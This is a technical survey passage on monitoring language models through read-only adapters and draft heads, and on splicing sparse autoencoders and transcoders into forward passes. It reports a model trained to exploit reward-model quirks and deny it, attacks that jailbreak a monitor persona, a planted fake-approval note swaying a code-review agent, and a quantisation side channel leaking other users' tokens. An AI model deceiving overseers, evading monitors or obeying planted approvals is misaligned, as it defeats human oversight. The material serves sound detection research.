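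Activated LoRA was designed for speed, not undisturbed observation. Keys and values from before the marker that activates the adapter are the same as the base model's, so the adapter can reuse the ones already in memory. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM and measured adapter calls up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. vLLM stores its cache in blocks and labels each with a hash of its tokens, the previous block's label and the identity of any adapter. Li and colleagues leave the adapter's identity out of the hash for blocks before the marker, so that the base model and the adapter can share them. They include it for blocks after the marker, so that the base model doesn't use the adapter's keys and values by mistake.

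In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) turned the technique into an auditing tool. They trained an "honest persona" as an adapter that stays off while the model answers. The software then switches the adapter on, inserts an instruction to review the answer, and collects a written review ending in pass or fail. It removes the review from the conversation history before the next turn. Developers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without making the main model more cautious.

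Dietz and colleagues tested a Llama-3.3-70B model that its developers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and to deny doing so. When they asked the model to review itself without the adapter, its responses disclosed none of its exploits. The best persona recognised 96.6% of the exploiting answers and 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, given only the text, recognised 46.1% and 98.3%.

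But that persona applied its adapter to the whole conversation, so it was reading recomputed activations. Versions that switched on only after the marker, and so read the native ones, did worse:

| Adapter applies to | Training answers from | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Whole conversation | The exploiting model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
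| Review only | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Review only | The exploiting model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

None of the four changed the answer under review, because the adapter was off when the model wrote it. They differ in what they read. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter that also acts on the conversation is more accurate because it can learn to amplify whatever the review will need. Greenewald and colleagues give a similar reason why activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank. A reader can therefore become more accurate by altering its own copy of the run. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review instructions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

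The high scores are also weak evidence that the persona reads the run's activations. When Dietz and colleagues switched it on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often listed the quirks it had learned to exploit. That knowledge must have come from the weights. The ordinary Llama lacked both those weights and the run's activations, so comparing it with the persona cannot show whether the weights or the activations mattered.

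One-way flow prevents the reader from changing the run, but the reader is still vulnerable to attacks through the run. In 30 attempts to make the main model misbehave, the persona never passed a harmful answer. An automated attacker that targeted the persona itself succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about jailbreaks to the review instruction stopped 50 further attempts on Qwen3-32B but made no difference on Gemma-3-27B.

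### Reading through the draft head

Many recent models come with a small *draft head*, which proposes the next few tokens for the full model to check in one pass. This technique, called speculative decoding, speeds up generation. The head is a single transformer layer with its own KV cache of the text so far, so a monitor can use it with little extra compute.

Zhang and colleagues replace the embedding of the next token with a trained vector, run the draft head, and pass its output to a linear classifier. They can repeat this with up to five trained vectors in a row. This reader runs only on text that the full model has already accepted. Its keys and values go to a scratch buffer, which the software discards after the reading, so later drafts never attend to them. Leaving them in the draft cache would mostly slow generation, because the full model still checks every proposal.

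One test was to detect user prompts that contradict the system prompt. On the 4-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, the best reader got 92.3%, 90.4% and 92.0% right. A probe that scores every token in a middle layer and keeps the maximum got 91.3%, 92.9% and 93.5%. With 300 test cases, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a classifier on the last token's activation, which got 78–82%. The draft head's advantage is that it needs fewer than 20,000 trained parameters and mostly reuses computation the system has already done.

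### How much does the original run add?

One-way readers leave the original run unchanged, which matters most if its activations reveal something that other activations would not. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether they do by keeping the model and the reader's design fixed and varying only the activations the reader saw.

The researchers gave four open models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. The models had to answer A or B without written reasoning. Each anecdote came once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint from the user about the right answer. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer and labelled a case positive if the model had answered differently without the hint. The model therefore agreed with the user in every case given to the reader, and the reader's task was to classify whether the hint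 had caused the agreement.

The reader was a rank-1 activated LoRA with a trained marker token, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the answer would have changed without the hint. To check that such a reader can detect information that exists only in activations, the researchers randomly added or subtracted a fixed random vector in Qwen3-14B's residual stream at the answer token. Trained readers could identify the sign, even though the text contained no clue to it.

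They also had to ensure that the reader read the original computation. Storing live caches was inconvenient, so they replayed the recorded tokens through the same model, with the same batch size, numerical precision and software versions. Across five random seeds on Qwen3-14B, readers trained on replayed caches learned almost exactly as well as readers trained on live ones. This result is enough to compare monitors, though equal accuracy doesn't prove that the activations were equal.

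Three controls changed the run while keeping most of what an observer could read in it:

- The *paraphrased* control used a language model to reword the anecdote.
- The *serialized* control kept every word but packed the whole conversation into one user message, with tags around each part.
- The *system-prompted* control kept the words and the turns, and added an opening instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay.

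For each control, the researchers trained and tested a separate reader on the altered version. All the readers had to predict the labels from the original run. The average AUROC over five seeds was:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asked the same question | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Logit margin of the original answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
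| Reader, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Reader, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reader, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reader, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Reading the original run always gave the highest average among the readers, but its lead over the strongest control was at most 0.014, or about 14 more correctly ranked pairs per 1,000. Scores were already close to the maximum, so on Qwen3-32B, where the lead was largest, it removed about a third of the ranking errors left by the serialized version. On Gemma 4 12B, the lead was 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero.

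The paraphrased control did much worse than the other two, but it tests something slightly different, because a reader of the paraphrase loses the exact words as well as the original activations. In about one in six cases on Qwen3-14B, rewording the anecdote also changed what the model would have answered without the hint. The other two controls isolate the activations better, and they reduced accuracy very little.

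Activations from a second reading of the same words were almost as useful as those from the first. A monitor may still need activations, because all three controls used activations from the same model. The similarity between the two readings is not very surprising, since in an ordinary transformer the weights and the exact tokens fix the activations, apart from rounding. A developer who keeps exact transcripts and the weights could probably do most of this kind of monitoring afterwards. Live access would still allow an earlier warning and avoid recomputing the cache. It would also be essential if something other than the text had shaped the activations, as the planted vector did.

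The logit margin, a single number from the original run, did nearly as well as the readers. It is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, and it works because a model that barely chose the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. Oldfield and colleagues found that every method did worse on cases where the paraphrase changed the label, with the logit margin's AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The reader of the original run had the highest average on these cases for all four models, often by more than before. The original activations may therefore matter most when the answer is sensitive to details of the input, although these subsets contained only about 126 to 172 test cases per seed.

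The second task used an agent that reviews code changes. A note planted in the tool's output claimed that a human had already approved the change, and the reader had to judge whether the note had caused the agent to accept the change. Only the two smaller models gave a usable mix of outcomes. Reading the original run beat the strongest control by about 0.01 on both. On Qwen3-14B, the logit margin was barely better than guessing (0.56, against 0.94 for the reader). On Gemma 4 12B, the logit margin slightly beat the reader, 0.82 to 0.80, but the interval for the difference again included zero.

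Access to the original run helped readers even when that run contained no hint. Oldfield and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B by training readers to predict whether a given hint would have changed the answer. All of these experiments used models that gave one-token answers without writing any reasoning, so the gain could be larger or smaller for an agent that works for hours.

### Where influence leaks back

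The proof assumes that positions interact only through attention. Several common components let them interact in other ways, which an attention mask does not block. Bit-level comparisons of runs with and without the reader can expose these leaks, but they are easier to find if you know which components to check.

Some models, including Qwen3.5, combine attention with recurrent layers, which fold each token into a running state. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) adapted such a model to predict patients' outcomes from heart recordings. They placed four trained prompts before the image and used a mask to stop the text from attending to them. The recurrent layers would have carried the prompts' contents past the mask, so Liang and colleagues also set the prompts' activations to zero at the input to every recurrent layer. The design as a whole is not read-only, because they deliberately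 let the image tokens read the prompts. Zeroing is safest at the start of a sequence, when the state is empty, because later a zero input may still cause a recurrent layer to forget part of its state. For a reader at the end of the text, the developer should save the state beforehand and restore it afterwards, because a running state has no separate entries to delete. Li and colleagues left recurrent designs such as Mamba out of their vLLM system.

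Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. According to *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), developers usually cap the number of tokens that each expert can process. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and 100 native tokens want it, ten reader tokens create an overflow of ten. Whether native tokens suffer depends on the rule for dropping the excess:

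- In *OpenMoE* (2024), the tokens that come later in the sequence lose their place, so a reader at the end would drop out before the native tokens.
- *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) also describes dropping tokens at random, which in this example would remove about nine native tokens on average.
- Under *expert-choice routing*, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest, so a reader token with a high score pushes out a native one.

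Expert-choice routing undermines the protection that causal models otherwise give automatically. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that, in a model with nine expert layers, the choice of tokens could carry more than 50 bits per token from later to earlier text. Losing a place with an expert may have little practical effect. In one diffusion model with this routing, *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that an average of 2.7% of tokens per layer got no routed expert, and these tokens still passed through shared experts. But any such loss changes the token's activation. LEAP's proof assumes that everything outside attention acts on one position at a time, so it covers a mixture-of-experts model only if each token's routing is independent of the other tokens.

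*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats expert layers as the exception, and states that in models without them one input in a batch cannot affect another. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found another route. To save memory and time, serving software often rounds activations to 8-bit numbers, and some configurations choose the rounding step from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch:

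step = (max − min) / 255

Suppose the native activations run from −1 to 1. The quantisation step is about 0.008, and a value of 0.300 becomes 0.298. If a reader token has an activation of 9, the step grows to about 0.039 and the same native value becomes 0.314. Using this effect in a batch of two, Foerster and colleagues could recover at least 99.6% of another user's tokens from small changes in their own output. vLLM's option for converting a model to 8-bit floating point at run time uses a shared step by default, as does dynamic quantisation in ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Using a separate step for each token prevents this leak.

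Running the reader in a separate pass, after the native activations are cached, also protects those activations from expert overflow and a shared rounding step. Other users' requests in the same batch would still be exposed.

A simpler problem is that reader tokens can shift the position numbers of native tokens. If a developer puts one reader token in front of three native tokens, the native tokens may move from positions 0, 1 and 2 to positions 1, 2 and 3, even with a perfect mask. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured this effect with padding tokens, which carry no content and are already hidden by the attention mask. For classifiers built on GPT-2, which learns a separate embedding for each position, changing the amount of padding before the text changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real tokens removed the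 effect. Kasa and colleagues saw no label changes in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which encodes positions by rotation.

The last leak occurs when the reader stays in the cache. It doesn't change the finished answer, but it becomes part of the context for the next turn, even if the software deletes the review from the visible conversation. Activated LoRA's adapter also computes the keys and values after the marker with altered weights, so if a developer wants the base model to use the reader's verdict, Greenewald and colleagues advise processing that text again with the base weights. The verdict is then part of the model's context, so what the model writes next is no longer native.

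## Sparse autoencoders inserted into the forward pass

GateWatch runs only the encoder half of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so nothing it computes returns to the network. Researchers often run the decoder too and replace the original activation with its output. This *splice* makes the SAE a perturbing instrument, because every later layer then computes from an approximation.

Researchers insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into the forward pass for two main reasons. First, if the network still predicts text well with the SAE in place, the SAE's features must hold most of the information that the later layers need. Second, once the network runs on these features, researchers can remove one and see how the output changes.

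### One activation through a splice

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the two halves of an SAE as:

- encoder: z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation, b is a learned offset, and z is a list with one number per feature, usually many times longer than x. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

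Older SAEs use a ReLU, which only sets negative numbers to zero, and add a penalty on the size of the numbers in z to make most of them zero. This penalty also shrinks the remaining numbers, so the reconstructed vector tends to be too short. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty. A third variant, JumpReLU, sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. L0 is the average number of nonzero features per token.

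Suppose the activation is again (2, 1), the output weights are again (1, −1), and an SAE has three features, k = 1 and no offset.

1. The encoder computes a number for each feature. The first feature has encoder weights (0.8, 0.4) and gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.0. The other two get 1.1 and 0.4.
2. TopK keeps the 2.0 and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies 2.0 by the first feature's direction, (0.9, 0.55), to get (1.8, 1.1).
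4. The software replaces (2, 1) with (1.8, 1.1), and the network continues from there. As before, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.731 to 0.668.

The difference between the original and the reconstruction, (0.2, −0.1), is the *error term*, and adding it back would restore the native run.

In a transformer, researchers usually replace the activation at every token position in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If they replace the residual stream, the later layers receive only reconstructions, and errors at earlier tokens reach later tokens through the KV cache. Replacing the output of a single attention or feed-forward block usually disturbs the model less, because that output is only one of the vectors added to the stream.

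A larger SAE usually reconstructs activations better, but perfect reconstruction isn't the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every activation its own feature. Those features would explain nothing, even though splicing the SAE into the forward pass wouldn't disrupt the model.

### Splice cost, KL and loss recovered

*Splice cost* is the rise in cross-entropy loss when an SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) spliced an SAE into the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, which raised the loss from 2.510 to 2.625 nats, a splice cost of 0.115. These average losses correspond to probabilities of 8.1% and 7.2% for the correct next token.

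Loss can miss a large change in the output. Suppose three tokens have native probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a splice changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is correct. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL is therefore the better test of whether the splice disturbed the output. Loss is still worth reporting, because KL also detects shifts in probability among wrong tokens, which may not matter to the question being studied.

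Many papers report neither number directly and give *loss recovered* instead:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss)

The ablated loss is measured after setting the activation to zero, which destroys the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison. If we assume an ablated loss of 10 nats for Qwen-2.5-7B, the splice above recovers (10 − 2.625) / (10 − 2.510), or 98.5%. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.75 nats would still recover 90%, even though it would more than halve the typical probability of the correct token. The score also depends on how badly the ablation breaks the model. With an ablated loss of 5 nats, the same Qwen splice would recover only 95.4%.

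Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. It scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation measure, but a language model would need only about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in.

Both figures describe the same splice. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to removing a large share of the training compute. The compute comparison is more informative for anyone using the spliced model to explain what GPT-4 could do that weaker models couldn't. It dates from 2024 and covers one SAE at one layer, so it doesn't show how much performance would be lost with the best current SAEs.

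### A high score from one direction

*Variance explained*, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, is 1 minus the squared error divided by the activations' total squared distance from their mean. Delisle and Tan show that this score can be almost perfect even when the SAE misses a third of nearly everything it was meant to describe.

The reason is that a few tokens have *massive activations*, enormous values in a few dimensions. Early feed-forward layers write them, and they cause attention heads to put much of their weight on those tokens regardless of what the tokens mean. Because of these activations, about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied lay along a single direction.

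In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds 99.888% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly. The SAE fails to explain 33% of the remaining 0.112%, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the SAE's score is 99.96%.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features per token on nine models and measured both the error and the splice cost:

| Model | Variance explained | Unexplained outside the main direction | Splice cost (nats) | Splice cost with bypass | Reduction |
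|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 99.0% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
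| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B explains the least variance, but splicing it in degrades the model least. Leaving out the main direction doesn't produce a reliable ranking either, since Pythia-70M then has the smallest error but the second-largest degradation. Models differ in how sensitive they are to errors, so measuring the degradation seems to require running the spliced model.

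These SAEs are small. Delisle and Tan trained them on 5 million tokens, while typical training runs use hundreds of millions or billions. The measured drops in performance from splicing them in come from one training run per model. Larger SAEs would probably degrade performance less.

Their remedy is the *bypass* in the table. They subtract the activation's component along the main direction, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before the next layer. One number per token therefore passes through unchanged. The standard SAE already reconstructed that number very well, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere.

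The improvement probably comes from features that the SAE no longer has to use for the main direction. In the three models Delisle and Tan examined for this, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations were partly aligned with that direction. On ordinary tokens, about 27 features were partly aligned with it in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with three or fewer in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. This would explain why the degradation from splicing in the SAE fell by 44% in Qwen and by no more than 11% in any other model. With 63 features instead of 64, to compensate for the extra number, the bypass SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction on Qwen.

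### Removing a feature from a spliced model

The main direction also distorts measurements researchers make after the splice. To measure a feature's importance, they often set it to zero in the reconstruction and record how much further the loss rises. A large rise seems to show that the model relies on that feature.

But an SAE can build the main direction out of several features whose components in other directions cancel. Suppose the main direction is (1, 0), and the SAE uses two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). When both have a value of 5, they add up to (6, 0). If a researcher removes the first, the reconstruction becomes (3, −4). The −4 was not in the original activation, and it may cause much of the damage to the model.

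Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each important feature that lies outside the main direction. In four of the most affected models, this caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. They also retrained each SAE from a different random start. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features had no close match in the second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

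With the bypass, the share of important features that recurred rose from 6% to 99.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 5.5% to 73% for GPT-2. A researcher with an existing SAE can get a similar result by excluding features aligned with the main direction from the ranking, although this does not reduce how much splicing in the SAE degrades the model. The two Gemma models, where the main direction is weakest, had recurrence rates of about 90% even without the bypass.

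Some published SAEs largely avoid the problem. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, for instance, rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, which removes the advantage of massive activations. In the rescaled space, the error outside the main direction is 1.03 times the total error, but in the original space it is 10.9 times as large. Interpreting a variance score therefore starts with knowing which version of the activations it describes.

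### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Any SAE makes some error, which can be compared with a random error of the same size. In an early 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small's residual stream, splicing in the SAE's reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This surprising result suggested that SAEs were making systematic errors in the features that most affected the model's output.

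The direction of an error matters because a network responds more to changes in some directions than in others. In the two-number network, for example, moving (2, 1) along (1, 1) has no effect. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions and vary much more along some than others. A purely random direction lies mostly in dimensions that the model hardly uses, so an error in that direction may be an unusually harmless one to compare with.

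Researchers first tried to correct for this by moving the activation toward another activation, either a real one or a random one with realistic statistics. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this also subtracts part of the original activation. The subtraction is especially damaging, so it made the random errors in this comparison look too harmful.

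Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the size of the SAE's error, and added it to the original activation. In one version, they used real activations from other texts. In the other, they generated random activations with the same mean and covariance (how much the dimensions vary and how they vary together) as real ones. Both kinds of error generally produced about as much KL divergence as the SAE's error. At layer 6, the KL divergence from the randomly generated version closely matched that of SAEs of different sparsity, but a gap remained at some other layers.

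The better comparison mostly removes the reason to think that SAE errors are peculiar. Splicing in the SAE still causes the same KL divergence, but this now seems to be because the errors lie largely in directions where the model's activations normally vary, to which the model is sensitive. Reconstructions may still differ from real activations in other ways, since Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that activations assembled from SAE features are less robust to small changes than real ones.

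### The predictable part of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the error consists of. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and split the error in two:

x − x̂ = linear error + nonlinear error

The linear part of the error is what the map predicts, and the nonlinear part is the rest. If the SAE has no feature for a direction the model uses, the error will contain that direction whenever the model uses it, and a linear map can predict this. The linear part should therefore include features the SAE has not yet learned.

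About half of the error vector was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. In the main comparisons, a linear probe on the activation explained 70–95% of the token-to-token variation in squared error. Large and small SAEs did badly on the same tokens.

As SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. When they added back either part of the error alone, the increase in loss from inserting the SAE fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

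If this pattern continues, making SAEs wider will reduce the loss added by splicing them in only up to a point. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that curves fitted to the reconstruction error of GPT-4 SAEs of many sizes fit much better with an added constant, which represents error that extra width can't remove. However, both results are extrapolations, and Engels and colleagues saw the nonlinear error fall slightly with width at some other layers.

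They also tried a slower but more thorough way to choose the active features for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. They also suggested adding a small channel alongside the SAE that carries part of the activation without making it sparse. The bypass that Delisle and Tan tested two years later is a one-dimensional channel of this kind. It makes the splice more accurate, but the SAE's features no longer explain the part of the activation that goes through the channel.

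### Training on the output instead of the activation

Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, KL divergence fell smoothly as SAE reconstruction error fell. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports a new kind of SAE for GPT-2 small that improves both reconstruction and the model's loss when the SAE is spliced in. But an SAE can reduce reconstruction error without reducing KL divergence or loss, because reconstruction error weights all directions equally.

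In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. During training, they spliced the SAE into a frozen GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and minimised the KL divergence between the spliced and original outputs, plus a sparsity penalty. For the same number of active features, splicing in these end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as splicing in ordinary ones.

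Many activations can lead to the same output, so a low splice cost doesn't guarantee that the SAE reconstructed the activation accurately. In the two-number network, an SAE that replaced (2, 1) with (5, 4) would have a splice cost of zero, even though both numbers are wrong. In a deeper network, the layers after the splice might compute the right answer in a different way.

Braun and colleagues found signs of this. At every later layer, the activations in the run with the end-to-end SAE were much further from the originals than in the run with an ordinary SAE, even when the two had the same splice cost. They therefore trained a third kind of SAE, with an extra penalty on the squared difference between spliced and original activations at all later layers. At layer 6, they compared one SAE of each kind:

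| Training target | Active features per token | Splice cost (nats) | Later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 0.145 | Closer to the originals |
| Output | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much further away |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | About as close as the first in late layers |

The third kind seems the best choice for studying how the later layers work, but it takes up to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE. The comparison also shows why the drop in a network's performance when an SAE is inserted is a weak test of an SAE trained to minimise that drop. An independent test has to measure something else, such as the activations in later layers.

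Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require training on the output from the start. He trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

The software recalculates α for every batch to give the two terms equal weight. This short final stage cut the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by 20–50%. It generally did at least as well as full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, except in the sparsest SAEs, which had 20 active features.

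Karvonen also tried small linear corrections after the SAE and low-rank changes to the model. Each gave a similar kind of improvement, but combining them added very little. He concluded that SAEs trained only on reconstruction share an error that is easy to correct. Some of it may be the linearly predictable error that Engels and colleagues described, although neither paper tests this.

An SAE that disrupts the model less when spliced in doesn't necessarily have better features. Karvonen's SAEs had mixed results on SAEBench, a set of tests for how well features match known concepts and how cleanly researchers can edit them. For SAEs with a ReLU, scores rose for finding and separating concepts but fell for removing misleading correlations. That drop may mean little, because Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that test too unreliable to use, along with another that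 removes features to disrupt a probe. It also found that the remaining tests were noisier than researchers had assumed.

Lee and Heimersheim studied the same question by adding single feature directions to GPT-2's activations and measuring the change in output. At similar sparsity, features from end-to-end SAEs had the weakest effect of the three kinds of SAE that Braun and colleagues had trained. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the strongest effect from these features, because training had selected them for their influence on the output. One possible reason for the weak effect is that the features point in more varied directions, including some to which the model is less sensitive.

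### Preserving what a probe can read

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) wanted a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions to make the same predictions as one trained on the original activations. He trained the SAEs to minimise both the ordinary reconstruction error and the disagreement between the two probes across many random labellings of the data.

The formula must include the reconstruction error because a probe can adapt to changes that the network can't. Suppose an SAE swapped the two numbers in every activation, so that (2, 1) became (1, 2). A new probe would learn the swapped positions and do as well as before. But the network's output weights are fixed at (1, −1), so the gap would change from 1 to −1 and the probability of "yes" from 0.731 to 0.269.

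In three matched pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, Deshpande's method reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6–11.4% with no loss in reconstruction, but reduced the KL divergence after a splice by only 1–3%. It did worse on a narrower task, in which the spliced models had to identify which of two named people was the recipient of something. Over 2,048 sentences, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE.

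Average performance on ordinary text can therefore improve while a particular ability gets worse. A researcher who splices an SAE into a model to study one task should measure the splice's effect on that task. The new method also did not concentrate concepts into fewer features. When Deshpande limited probes to five SAE features on Pythia-160M, the probes did very slightly worse with the new method's SAE than with the ordinary one.

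### Several layers at once

To trace how a feature in one layer produces a feature in another, a researcher needs SAEs in both. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted up to 15 SAEs at once into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. With three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the total loss was 3.55 nats. With five, it was almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone.

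Errors probably compound because each SAE learned to reconstruct the unmodified model's activations, but every SAE after the first receives activations that an earlier one has already altered. The number of SAEs isn't the only factor, since seven SAEs gave a lower loss (7.83 nats) than five SAEs in different layers.

Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by adapting the model to the SAEs. They froze the model's original weights and the SAEs, then trained small LoRA adapters in the attention and feed-forward blocks to make the spliced model's output match the original's. The loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. On Gemma 2 models with a single SAE, the adapters cut the loss added by splicing by 30–55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. They also improved the spliced model's results on the MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA benchmarks.

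The adapted model's output is closer to the native run, but its weights differ. In the experiments with several SAEs, Chen and colleagues also adapted layers before the splices, so even the activations entering the first SAE could differ from the native ones. A later layer may have learned to correct a particular SAE's mistakes, and a researcher tracing the computation could mistake that correction for part of the original model. For this reason, Karvonen prefers to fine-tune the SAE instead. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and add back each SAE's error term, which restores the native run but leaves part of every spliced activation unexplained.

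## Replacement models and the error terms that correct them

Adding back an SAE's error term restores the native run because the reconstruction and the error always sum to the original activation:

x = x̂ + e

The correction works for any SAE, however bad. In the two-number network, an SAE that reconstructed (2, 1) as (0, 0) would have an error of (2, 1), and the corrected splice would still be exact. The unchanged output is therefore not evidence that the features are good.

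The correction is useful because it lets a researcher change one feature without also letting in the reconstruction error. Suppose the researcher raises feature j by an amount δ and keeps e as it was. If vⱼ is that feature's decoder direction, then:

new activation = (x̂ + δvⱼ) + e = x + δvⱼ

The encoder, the other features and the error all drop out, so editing a feature in this way is the same as steering the original model with the vector δvⱼ.

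In the example, the active feature has a value of 2.0 and a direction of (0.9, 0.55). Halving it with the error term in place gives (2, 1) − (0.9, 0.55) = (1.1, 0.45), and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.731 to 0.657. Without the error term, the network would receive (0.9, 0.55) and the probability would fall to 0.587. Nearly half of this larger fall comes from the reconstruction error, but a researcher comparing it with the native run might attribute all of it to the feature.

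### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place in the network, but not how the next feed-forward block transforms it. A *transcoder* has the same two halves as an SAE, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. Transcoders may also recover the network's own components better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that, in a test network whose true features were known, the transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for an SAE's.

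Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature at layer 3, for example, reads the residual stream at layer 3 and can write to the feed-forward output of layer 3 and of every later layer:

- feature values at layer ℓ: a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))
- predicted output of block ℓ: ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

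Models often amplify the same information over many layers. Separate transcoders for each layer need a new feature at every one of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, with 30 million features and 235 active per token, the error was 21.7%.

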